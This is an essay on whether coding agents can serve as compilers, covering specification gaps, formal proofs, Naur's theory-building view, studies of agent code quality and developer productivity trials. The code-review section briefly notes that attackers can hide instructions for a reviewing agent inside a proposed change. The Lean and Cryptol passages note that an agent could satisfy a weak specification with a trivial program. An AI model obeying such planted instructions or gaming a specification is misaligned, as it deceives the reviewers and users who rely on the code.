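A compiler translates from a language with defined meanings. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the computer-security firm Trail of Bits, describes the compiler's one job as changing a program's form while preserving its meaning. The compiler may choose which part of the processor holds a number, or reorganise a loop to run faster, but it may not change what the program does. The language's definition covers even small details. The 1954 FORTRAN report already defined a/b/c as (a/b)/c, so 24/4/2 is 3, not 12. It also specified that dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so 7/2 is 3. A programmer who knows the rules can work out the result before running the program.

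English has no such rules. Suppose a manager asks for a list of "diabetics and patients over 65 with no recent visit". She might want every diabetic, or only the diabetics who have not visited recently. A model has to choose a reading from context and what people usually mean, and it may choose differently the next time.

The variation in a model's answers, which critics of the compiler comparison often stress, is probably a lesser problem than the gaps in natural-language instructions. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* explains that the randomness is largely intentional. A provider can switch most of it off, and the model will then give nearly the same answer every time, though that answer may be wrong. Two C compilers will also translate one program into different machine instructions, and that is acceptable because the definition of C establishes which differences matter. In *LLMs could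 be, but shouldn't be compilers*, alpaylan argues that the important change is that natural-language instructions leave gaps by default, so "many distinct programs can satisfy the same prompt".

Older programming languages have gaps too. An SQL query that doesn't request a particular order may return the same records in one order today and another tomorrow. The definition of SQL identifies this gap, so programmers know to request an order when they need one, but nobody has a comparable list of gaps for English.

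A user might try to supply the missing definitions in the prompt. In a related study, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source coding models formal rules for how a programming language works and had them predict how programs would behave under those rules. The models did especially badly when the researchers had altered the rules, because they relied on what they had learned in training instead of the rules they were given. A compiler, by contrast, applies an unusual rule as reliably as a familiar one. The models also got worse as the programs became more complex. The best commercial models may do better, and predicting what a program will do is a different task from writing one.

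Compilers are also trusted for a social reason. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes a production compiler as the work of a software community and not just a piece of code. Thousands of projects use the same compiler, so someone has usually found and reported a fault before it affects any particular user. A prompt that a manager wrote this morning hasn't been tested by other users in this way.

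Defenders of the comparison reply that if people can check the code and it passes, it doesn't matter whether a model, a compiler or a student wrote it. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* points out that engineers of every kind build systems out of unreliable parts. *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs* describes a proposal to do this with models by feeding errors and failed tests back to them, much as coding agents do. A proof is stronger than a test, since it can cover every possible input.

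The software library whenwords relies entirely on this idea. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) announced it as a library that contains no code. It consists of tests and a detailed description of five functions, which convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Users have an agent write the functions in whatever language they need. Its author tried seven languages, from Ruby to Bash, as well as Excel formulas. People use compilers in the same way, since they keep the source text and regenerate the output whenever they like. Teams that work with agents more often save the generated code and lose the conversation that led to it.

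The reply is sound, but tests and proofs check only the requirements someone has written into them. That limit is manageable for whenwords, because phrases for elapsed time are a small, self-contained subject that its author could describe in full. For most software, an agent can serve as a compiler only to the extent that someone can fully describe what they want.

### The case against English

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought English was the wrong language for programming. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) challenged advocates of programming in English, who assumed that exact notation was what made programming hard. He argued that changing how a person communicates with a machine can change the total amount of work, not just how they divide it. Communicating takes work too, so a poor choice of language can leave both with more to do.

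His evidence came from the history of mathematics. In his telling, Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and algebra in the Islamic world died out when its practitioners went back to writing everything in words. European mathematicians such as Descartes and Leibniz then designed symbols that let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. This history is very compressed, but a simple example shows what he meant. The sentence "three times a number less five equals the number plus seven" has two readings. If it means 3x − 5 = x + 7, the number is 6. If it means 3(x − 5) = x + 7, the number is 11. Someone writing the equation has to choose one reading, and a few mechanical rules then give the answer.

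Dijkstra added that formal notation rules out a great deal of nonsense, and that the "naturalness" of our native languages is just the ease with which we can write nonsense in them without noticing. He suspected that machines that took instructions in English would be as hard to build as to use.

Machines that can be programmed in English now exist, and for small jobs they are much easier to use than Dijkstra expected. One reason is that an agent translates the English into a formal language such as Python, where error messages and tests catch many of the mistakes he worried about. But formal notation doesn't protect against a program that makes sense but does something the user didn't intend.

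Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why writing a complete specification before coding begins doesn't solve the problem. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, storing a list in a fixed-size block of memory gives it a maximum length that nobody asked for. Second, a choice made during implementation may suggest a useful addition. A programmer building the search command for a text editor might reuse a routine that also accepts wildcards, and then decide to offer wildcards to users.

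Both things could happen at the clinic. A single text message holds 160 characters, so the reminder may not have room for directions to the building. The messaging service may also turn out to pass on replies, so patients could cancel by text. As with the skipped invoices, a manager who never sees the program being built won't learn about either unless the agent recognises that there is a decision to make and tells her.

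Berry and Wing (1984) looked at two methods that had produced good software. In one, developers write a specification before the program, and in the other they build a rough prototype first. Berry and Wing proposed that both may succeed because the final program is the developers' second careful pass through the problem. If they were right, somebody who accepts the first program an agent produces misses the second pass. But agents make prototypes so quickly that people can build one, see what is wrong and start again, which few had time to do when each version took weeks.

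A complete English description is simpler than the code for some programs but not for others. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) treats it as a misconception that specifications are simpler than the code they describe, which would mean that writing them in English saves hardly any work. The Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, are a counterexample. Panchekha lists at least half a dozen ways to compute them, all of which satisfy the same short specification but differ enormously in speed. Plain recursion, which recalculates the earlier numbers repeatedly, needs about 41 billion function calls to reach the fiftieth, while a simple loop needs about 50 additions. The method is the difficult part here, so a person who leaves it to a model saves a lot of work.

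The clinic's program, by contrast, uses a loop that any beginner could write, and nearly everything else in it is a rule about who should get which message and when. An exact English description of those rules would probably be longer than the Python.

### Thirty-two reminder programs

Earlier the clinic chose to text patients two days ahead. Suppose the manager had instead typed "remind patients the day before" and left the rest to an agent. That instruction leaves many questions open, including the five below. The second column shows what an agent might do if not told otherwise.

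| Question | A plausible default | What happens if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For a Monday appointment, should the text go out on Friday? | No, on Sunday | Patients who want to cancel can't reach anyone, and their slots stay empty |
| Should a patient with two appointments on one day get two texts? | Yes | The patient may mention it at the desk |
| Should someone who booked today for tomorrow get a text? | Yes | The patient is mildly annoyed |
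| Should the text name the department? | Yes | A relative sees the phone and learns something private |
| If a text fails, should the program try email? | No | The patient hears nothing, misses the appointment and seems to have forgotten it |

Each of the five questions has two answers, which can be combined in any way. That makes 2⁵ = 32 different programs, all of which remind patients the day before. With ten such questions there would be 1,024.

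An agent settles most questions of this kind by default. Researchers were already trying to automate this in 1977, when Balzer et al. reported in *Informality in Program Specifications* on a prototype that used context to complete partial descriptions. They had tried it on a few examples. A modern agent can use far more context. If the clinic's existing code has a function for finding the previous working day, the agent will probably use it and send Monday's reminders on Friday.

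An agent that guesses well on each question can still get at least one wrong. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of guessing what the manager would want on each of the five questions, and the guesses are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent per question, it is about 59 percent. In practice the guesses are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that understands the clinic well should do better on all of them.

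The agent can also ask the manager questions. If the manager answers two of the five, the chance of a fully correct program in the 80 percent case rises from 33 to 51 percent. But a manager who receives twenty questions may start accepting whatever the agent suggests, so it helps to ask only the ones that matter. The question about the department's name matters most here, and it is easy to miss because naming the department looks like a helpful detail.

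Trial runs reveal some of the rest. The agent can run the program on last month's appointments and show the manager the texts it would have sent. She would probably notice the Sunday dates and the patients with two messages. She wouldn't find out about failed texts, because a trial doesn't send any. Once the program is in use, a patient who misses an appointment because a text failed will seem to have forgotten it, the problem the reminders were meant to solve.

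Well-chosen tests can settle the questions exactly. A test that expects a text on Friday for a Monday appointment eliminates 16 of the 32 programs, and one suitable test for each question leaves a single program. If every test uses a patient with one Wednesday appointment, booked weeks ago, and a successful reminder, even a hundred tests eliminate no programs unless they also check the wording. If the agent writes the tests itself, they are likely to reflect the same guesses as the program, and all of them will pass.

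So the scarce ability is thinking of the questions, and programmers aren't the only people who have it. A receptionist would quickly see the problem with Sunday texts and with naming the department. A programmer is more likely to ask about two appointments on one day, or about a message that fails, because programmers have seen many loops run twice and many messages go missing.

### Explaining a task to another person

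Perhaps the difficulty has little to do with computers. In *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?*, an article in the MIT Press Reader, the Brown University computer scientist Michael Littman describes a pilot study of how well people explain a task to one another. He and his collaborators recruited pairs of people online and explained a version of the problem of computing an average to one member of each pair. They tested that person to make sure they had understood, and then had them explain the task to their partner in their own words. When the researchers tested the partners, it was "roughly a coin flip" whether they could do it.

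Littman compares this with programming, where novices asked to write code to compute an average fail more than half the time. He concludes that English is almost as error-prone as a programming language. If he is right, much of what beginners find hard about programming would remain even if nobody had to learn Python.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The study used a single task, and the article does not report how many pairs took part or name a published paper with the details. A receiver might fail because of a poor explanation, inattention or trouble with the arithmetic. It would help to know how receivers did when the researchers explained the task directly. The article also doesn't mention whether receivers could ask questions, as people normally do when instructions confuse them.

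A language model also differs from a human receiver because it has seen many descriptions of averages, so it may produce the right program from a muddled explanation that a person couldn't follow. Littman caught GPT making mistakes on this task, such as rounding all the numbers before averaging them, but current models would seldom do that. When the user wants something slightly unusual, though, the same familiarity may lead a model to supply the ordinary version. A good follow-up study would use a task with an uncommon rule and give the senders' explanations to several models.

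### Goals that a machine can check

Some goals, unlike "remind patients the day before", leave nothing to interpretation. One example is proving a mathematical statement written in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that comes with a program to check every step. Once the statement is fixed, a model can try thousands of approaches and the checker will reject every faulty proof. This is one reason AI systems have been able to settle hard mathematical problems.

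The same approach works for software. Ryan Scott (2026), of the software company Galois, gives a small demonstration in Cryptol, a language for specifying cryptographic programs. His function flips all eight binary digits of a number, so that 0 becomes 255 and 127 becomes 128. He asks the system to prove that applying the function twice gives back the original number, and it succeeds. When he asks it to prove that applying the function once leaves the number unchanged, it returns 0 as a counterexample.

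The first of these properties is true and proved, but it would be almost useless as a specification, because a function that returns its input unchanged also gives back the original number when applied twice. An agent given only that property could write a program that flips no digits, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

This kind of mistake is easy to make. Here is a Lean statement about the clinic's reminders, with days numbered in sequence:

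```lean
theorem remind_correct (appts : List Appointment)
    (today : Nat) (a : Appointment) :
    a ∈ toRemind appts today ↔
      a ∈ appts ∧ a.day = today + 1 ∧ a.cancelled = false
```

In words, an appointment is on the reminder list exactly when it is one of the clinic's appointments, falls tomorrow and is not marked as cancelled. It is easy to miss that this statement covers only which appointments are on the list, not how many times each one appears. Lean would accept a program that listed every appointment twice, and every patient would get two texts.

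*Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language designed to prevent such gaps. The programmer writes only specifications, and a model writes the code and the proofs. The system requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous, so the model has no freedom over what the program does. The reminder statement would fail because lists with and without repeats both satisfy it. Nobody has to read the generated code, and the specifications can be shorter than the code they replace, but producing the proofs is still expensive. *Djinnlang* concludes that under these conditions the difference between a specification language and a programming language "essentially disappears", and it still calls the person who writes the specifications "the programmer". Parnas said much the same about automatic programming in 1985.

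An unambiguous specification can also be wrong. The clinic could specify precisely that Monday's reminders go out on Sunday. Parnas raised this problem with proofs of the missile-defence software, writing that even with a formal specification, there would be no way to prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. Proofs were also very hard to produce at the time, and the ones he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Models have made proofs much easier to obtain, but there is still no way to prove that a specification matches what people expect.

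These statements are easier to write in mathematics, where an open problem usually has an agreed wording and someone only has to translate it into Lean, though even that takes care. A clinic has no agreed wording to start from. The ideal author would know both formal logic and how clinics run, and few people do. A model can draft the statement from the manager's English, but somebody then has to judge whether the draft matches what she meant, and the proof checker can't help with that. The manager probably can't read Lean. She could instead ask the agent for examples of what the statement would require in the awkward cases her English instruction left open, such as a Monday appointment or a patient with two bookings, and decide each one herself.

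## Whether someone has to understand the code

If the manager decides every awkward case and all the tests pass, the clinic will have a working reminder program whose code nobody there has read. Whether that matters depends largely on what happens when the program has to change. Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, and that the code and documentation are secondary. If he was right, a machine that produces code hasn't taken over the main part of programming.

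### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Most people speak their own language grammatically but can't explain its grammar, so they have the ability without the theory. Ryle also held that acting intelligently can't just mean following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need more rules for following the first ones, and so on forever.

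Having a theory also means knowing where it applies. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's mechanics until she can see that the law applies to both a pendulum and a planet. Naur thought that nobody could write down criteria for this kind of similarity, just as nobody could for recognising a face or a tune.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, explain why the code is written as it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing design. At the clinic, she would know that reminders go out two days ahead so that staff can refill cancelled slots. If the clinic added phone consultations that it could fill at an hour's notice, she would see that reminders for them could go out later.

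Naur's main evidence was a story about a compiler. One group of programmers, A, had written a compiler that worked very well. A second group, B, had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from A. When B submitted its plans, A found several major cases where B had not used facilities the compiler already had, though the documentation discussed them at length, and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

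Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He called rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", but in the same passage he made the weaker claim that reviving a program is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. He advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

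### The argument against displacement

Applied to coding agents, Naur's view gives the following argument:

1. Software that people rely on has to keep changing.
2. Changing it without spoiling it takes a theory of the program.
3. Nobody can get that theory from the code and documents alone.
4. A coding agent has only code and documents to go on.
5. So people have to hold the theory, and programming survives as a human skill.

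Naur similarly concluded in 1985 that employers should stop treating programmers as easily replaceable and give them a status like that of engineers and lawyers.

Hardly anyone disputes that software has to change, but Naur's own advice to start afresh offers a way to change it without understanding the existing code, and agents have made starting afresh much easier. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent that Claude Code built from a 926-word specification. The new agent then wrote a correct version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus treats the specification as the thing to keep and the code as replaceable, as in whenwords. A bookkeeping system, though, contains years of small decisions about disputed invoices and reminder emails, and a rewrite would lose any that the specification didn't mention.

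The claim that nobody can get a theory from text is less clear. The compiler story involves one team, with no comparison group, and B might have done better with more time or more careful reading. Naur's argument from similarity is also weaker now. Phones recognise faces although nobody has written down the criteria, because the software learned from examples, as language models do. So even if no document can state a program's theory in full, it doesn't follow that only a person can have one.

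Some evidence suggests that agents form a picture of the program as they work. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while the model edited code, and trained simple classifiers to read properties of the program from that activity. This worked for both the current program and versions the agent had not yet written. It falls well short of Ryle's standard, which requires explanation and justification.

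Agents often explain code well, but the code may not contain the reason for a choice. If the clinic's manager asks why reminders go out two days ahead, an agent that has only the code might give the plausible but wrong answer that patients need time to arrange transport. The actual reason is to leave time to refill cancelled slots, and a one-line comment saying so would have prevented the mistake. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md serve the same purpose for a whole project, but they cover only the reasons somebody has thought to write down.

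How much of a program's theory can be written down is in dispute. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) disagrees with Naur. It argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it. But agents' need for a written theory doesn't show that anyone can write one. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) contrasts Naur's view with literate programming, in which the author embeds the code in prose that explains it. Its proponents hold that good prose conveys a program's theory very effectively. If Naur is right, the model can't learn the theory, and the programmer has to keep all of it in mind.

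### Agents on code they didn't write

Agents routinely change programs without any contact with the people who wrote them, so we can test the claim that changing a program well requires a theory of it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that the best agents resolve more than 80 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. Much maintenance evidently doesn't require talking to the original team.

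That result is compatible with Naur's view. He observed that programmers can usually make a given change correctly in many ways, some of which extend the program's design while others are patches that damage it. The damage would appear only when somebody made the next change, and SWE-bench doesn't include that step.

Two studies from 2026 do include it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of some functions, and had an agent rewrite them so that the existing tests passed. The agent then worked on the benchmark's original issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human one. They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the agent did worse starting from agent code than from human code, by up to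 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in five coding systems. They assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of its own. The table shows how often the agent completed the new task and passed all the tests for earlier tasks.

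| Later tasks | Starting from the developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| The agent's code already failed an earlier test (1,349) | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| The agent's code passed every earlier test, and the new task was still to do (619) | 54.3% | 57.0% |

When their earlier work was correct, the agents built on it about as well as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents do harm mainly by leaving failures behind, and much less by writing code that is hard to build on. But they hid the tests from the agents, so the agents had no direct way to find out that an earlier change had gone wrong. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, and in another 38 percent its code ran but did the wrong thing.

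The two studies disagree about agent code that passes its tests, perhaps because the later one used newer models or smaller projects. But in both, many of the problems came from behaviour that no test available to the agent had ruled out. For example, an agent skipped the invoices that had no due date. Somebody who knew what the earlier change was for might have noticed this, and a better set of tests might also have caught it.

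Neither study refutes Naur. Half the projects that Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, and each sequence had only three changes. Naur was writing about large programs, including one of about 200,000 lines, and the compiler he described decayed over ten years. Both studies also measured whether agents could build on the code, not whether people could.

### Quality in real projects

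Projects in use provide longer-term evidence, though researchers have less control over them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar ones that did not adopt Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent, code complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow) rose by 42 percent, and both stayed high.

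Much of this came from having more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for each project's size and pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and increased complexity by about 9 percent. They estimate that canceling the early gain in speed would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity, so complexity doesn't explain why the gain faded. They suspect it faded because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

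They had no record of which model each project used, and Cursor offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The data end in August 2025, so the results apply to much weaker models than those of late 2026. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, after many of these projects had adopted Cursor.

The sessions in *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), are more recent and come only from developers who agreed to have their work logged. In the first release, from April 2026, 44 percent of agent-written code survived into users' commits. Vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor use to distinguish vibe coding from professional work. By September, the collection had more than tripled, to almost 18,000 sessions. The share of code that survived had risen to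 59 percent, and vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone.

Better models may explain some of the improvement, but the participants changed too, with the number of projects rising from 205 to 707. The sessions cover eight widely used agents, and Claude Code accounts for 69 percent of the sessions. Baumann and colleagues compare ways of working rather than models, so their results don't show how the strongest models perform.

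The security figures are only indirect evidence about reading code, because Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, even if someone checked every line. The rates were 0.47 weaknesses per thousand lines for vibe coding, 0.12 for code that people wrote alone, and 0.15 where people and agents both contributed. The low rate for shared work suggests that using an agent doesn't by itself make code unsafe, although the kinds of project may also have differed.

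Semgrep, an automatic checker, found these weaknesses by matching patterns, so some may be harmless. A third of them break one rule, which forbids build scripts from referring to an outside tool by a label that its owner can later attach to different code. Survival is also an imperfect measure. Vibe coders kept 65 percent of the agent's code, more than people who shared the work with it, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect better code or less checking.

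Help with understanding existing code remained the most common specific request, at 18 percent of prompts in the September data. So people who work with agents still want to understand programs, but they often ask the agent to explain them.

Results for ordinary bugs are more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, in popular Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most differences were not statistically significant. But the study covered only changes that the projects had accepted, and the agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks.

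The style of the code also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that Claude Code's changes were much larger and more deeply nested than the others', while the typical change from Codex, Devin or a person contained no comments. So a result for one agent may not hold for another. In September 2026, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, the plan for a large study of such effects, described agents' long-term effect on maintainability as largely unexplored.

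### Whether people still need to read it

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus makes the best case for not reading most code. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time reviewing one another's changes, but studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. Agents make review harder because they write more code and it looks plausible, so a tired reviewer approves it once the tests pass. A second, independent agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests for every change. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

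Some practitioners already work in roughly this way. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) says that line-by-line review by humans is increasingly a waste of time. He recommends having an agent review the code while another person reads the agent's report and checks that the change was worth making.

Monperrus draws on existing research and offers no new experiment. He accepts that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer inside a proposed change. He suggests using several different models, which should help with shared blind spots but does not fully protect against hidden instructions.

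The research Monperrus cites to show that reviewers seldom find deep errors also supports Naur in one respect, because it found that much of the value of review lay in spreading knowledge through the team. Monperrus replies that agents can write a better explanation of each change than a busy colleague would. But he concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Naur thought a new programmer could acquire a program's theory only through close work of that kind.

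Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that someone has to understand the code. They argue that deciding what to build and verifying the result both require a deep human understanding of the code, the business and its context. They think AI is still so unreliable that a team shipping critical software without fully testing and understanding it would endanger itself and its customers. Even if agents become reliable, they add, societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

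The argument about reliability will weaken as agents improve, but the one about accountability might not. Still, the crane comparison suggests that accountability depends little on reading code. A crane operator has to know what the crane can lift and when to stop, but doesn't have to inspect every weld. Both sides want people to remain responsible for risky software. They disagree about whether someone can know a system well enough to be responsible for it after reading little or none of its code.

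### Getting software to work and answering for it

The manager can get much of the reminder program right through examples and trial runs, without reading Python. An agent can make most of the repairs, and the results from Pan and colleagues suggest that it can keep building on its own code as long as someone or something catches its mistakes.

Whoever answers for a program has to explain what it did and have good reason to believe the explanation. Suppose a clinic's program sends a patient a reminder that names the department, a relative sees it, and the patient complains. The clinic has to explain why the program included the department, though it may be that nobody there decided to include it. It also has to find out how many other patients received such messages and show that it won't happen again. An agent could search the code and the message log in minutes and would probably get the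 facts right. But the person who signs the reply needs a reason to believe them, such as a log she can check herself or the opinion of someone competent who has looked at the code.

This is close to what Naur meant by having a theory, since it involves explaining and justifying the program. But much of the knowledge is about the clinic rather than the code. The manager knows who might see a patient's phone and what harm that could do, which a programmer who understood every line might not know.

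Someone can be accountable for code without understanding it. A restaurant owner may be liable for a gas boiler that she couldn't repair, so she pays a qualified engineer to inspect it. Similarly, a few experts could examine the dangerous parts of software and investigate failures, while most changes go through with no human reading them. Employers would still need people who understand code, but for a much smaller share of it, and those experts would need enough practice to keep the skill. A rule requiring a human inspector would protect customers only if the inspector could find faults that the agents had missed; otherwise, it would mainly establish who was responsible when something failed.

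## How much faster developers work with AI tools

If agents can write, test and even review most changes, developers should finish their work much sooner. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how long developers take with AI tools, and their results range from less than half the usual time to a fifth longer than usual. The tools improved a great deal over those years, and the studies also differ in their tasks, their participants and what they counted as work.

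Some studies measure how long developers take to finish a fixed task, and others measure how much work they finish in a week. A developer who needs half as long for each task can finish twice as many, so a 50 percent saving in time is equivalent to a 100 percent rise in output.

### Before agents, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments tested autocomplete and similar tools, and their results are now out of date, though people still quote the first one. For that experiment, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The researchers gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. The server had to pass twelve tests,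 which everyone could see. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, so Copilot users needed 55.8 percent less time. The estimate is rough because so few people took part. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 21 to 89 percent.

The task suited the tool, since the model's training data probably included many programs similar to a basic web server. Three of the four researchers also worked at Microsoft or at GitHub, which makes Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller effect. For example, in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they did at work. Those with AI features took about 21 percent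 less time, again with a wide confidence interval.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed the largest early experiment, a set of trials with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. The companies chose at random who got Copilot first and counted the pull requests each developer completed. Developers who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests a week.

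That figure combines three very uncertain results: 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer. Its standard error is 10.3 points, so anything from about 6 to 46 percent would fit the data. One reason for the uncertainty is that many developers didn't take up the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised the share to 42.5 percent, but the company ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too.

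Cui and colleagues also found that less experienced developers at Microsoft were more likely to take up Copilot and gained more from it.

### METR's first trial

By early 2025, developers could hand whole tasks to an agent inside their code editor. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested such tools between February and June 2025 on work that developers had already planned. For the study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

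Each developer listed real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each issue took, including corrections after review, and usually recorded their screens.

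Flipping the coin for each task instead of each person has a big advantage in a small trial. If eight developers had worked with AI and the other eight without it, one or two unusually fast people could have decided the result. Instead, every developer did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers also described their tasks before the coin flip, so using AI couldn't change what counted as a task. In a study that counts pull requests, someone using AI might split one job into three and seem three times as productive.

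The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues found that allowing AI increased completion time by 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent.

The developers hadn't noticed that AI slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. For a job that takes 100 minutes by hand, they would have guessed about 80 minutes with AI, but the actual time was about 119. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, but they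 misjudged the effect of AI.

Programmers sometimes underestimate how much AI tools help them. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, they guessed that Copilot had made them 35 percent more productive, well below the measured gain.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it didn't help.
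- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, much like what Naur called a theory.

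In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Waiting took only 4 percent of their time. Becker and colleagues found evidence against some obvious objections, such as that the models were outdated or the editor was unfamiliar. They found no clear sign that people improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. But they warned that 16 developers were too few to establish any single cause, and that AI might well save time on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know.

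### Who and what the second trial missed

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

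Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't show that AI saved any time. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than the estimates, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared doing too much by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to put up with working without AI.

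An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes by hand.

| Tasks | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that AI barely helps with | 700 | 665 | 5% |
| Three that suit AI very well | 300 | 60 | 80% |
| All ten | 1,000 | 725 | 27.5% |

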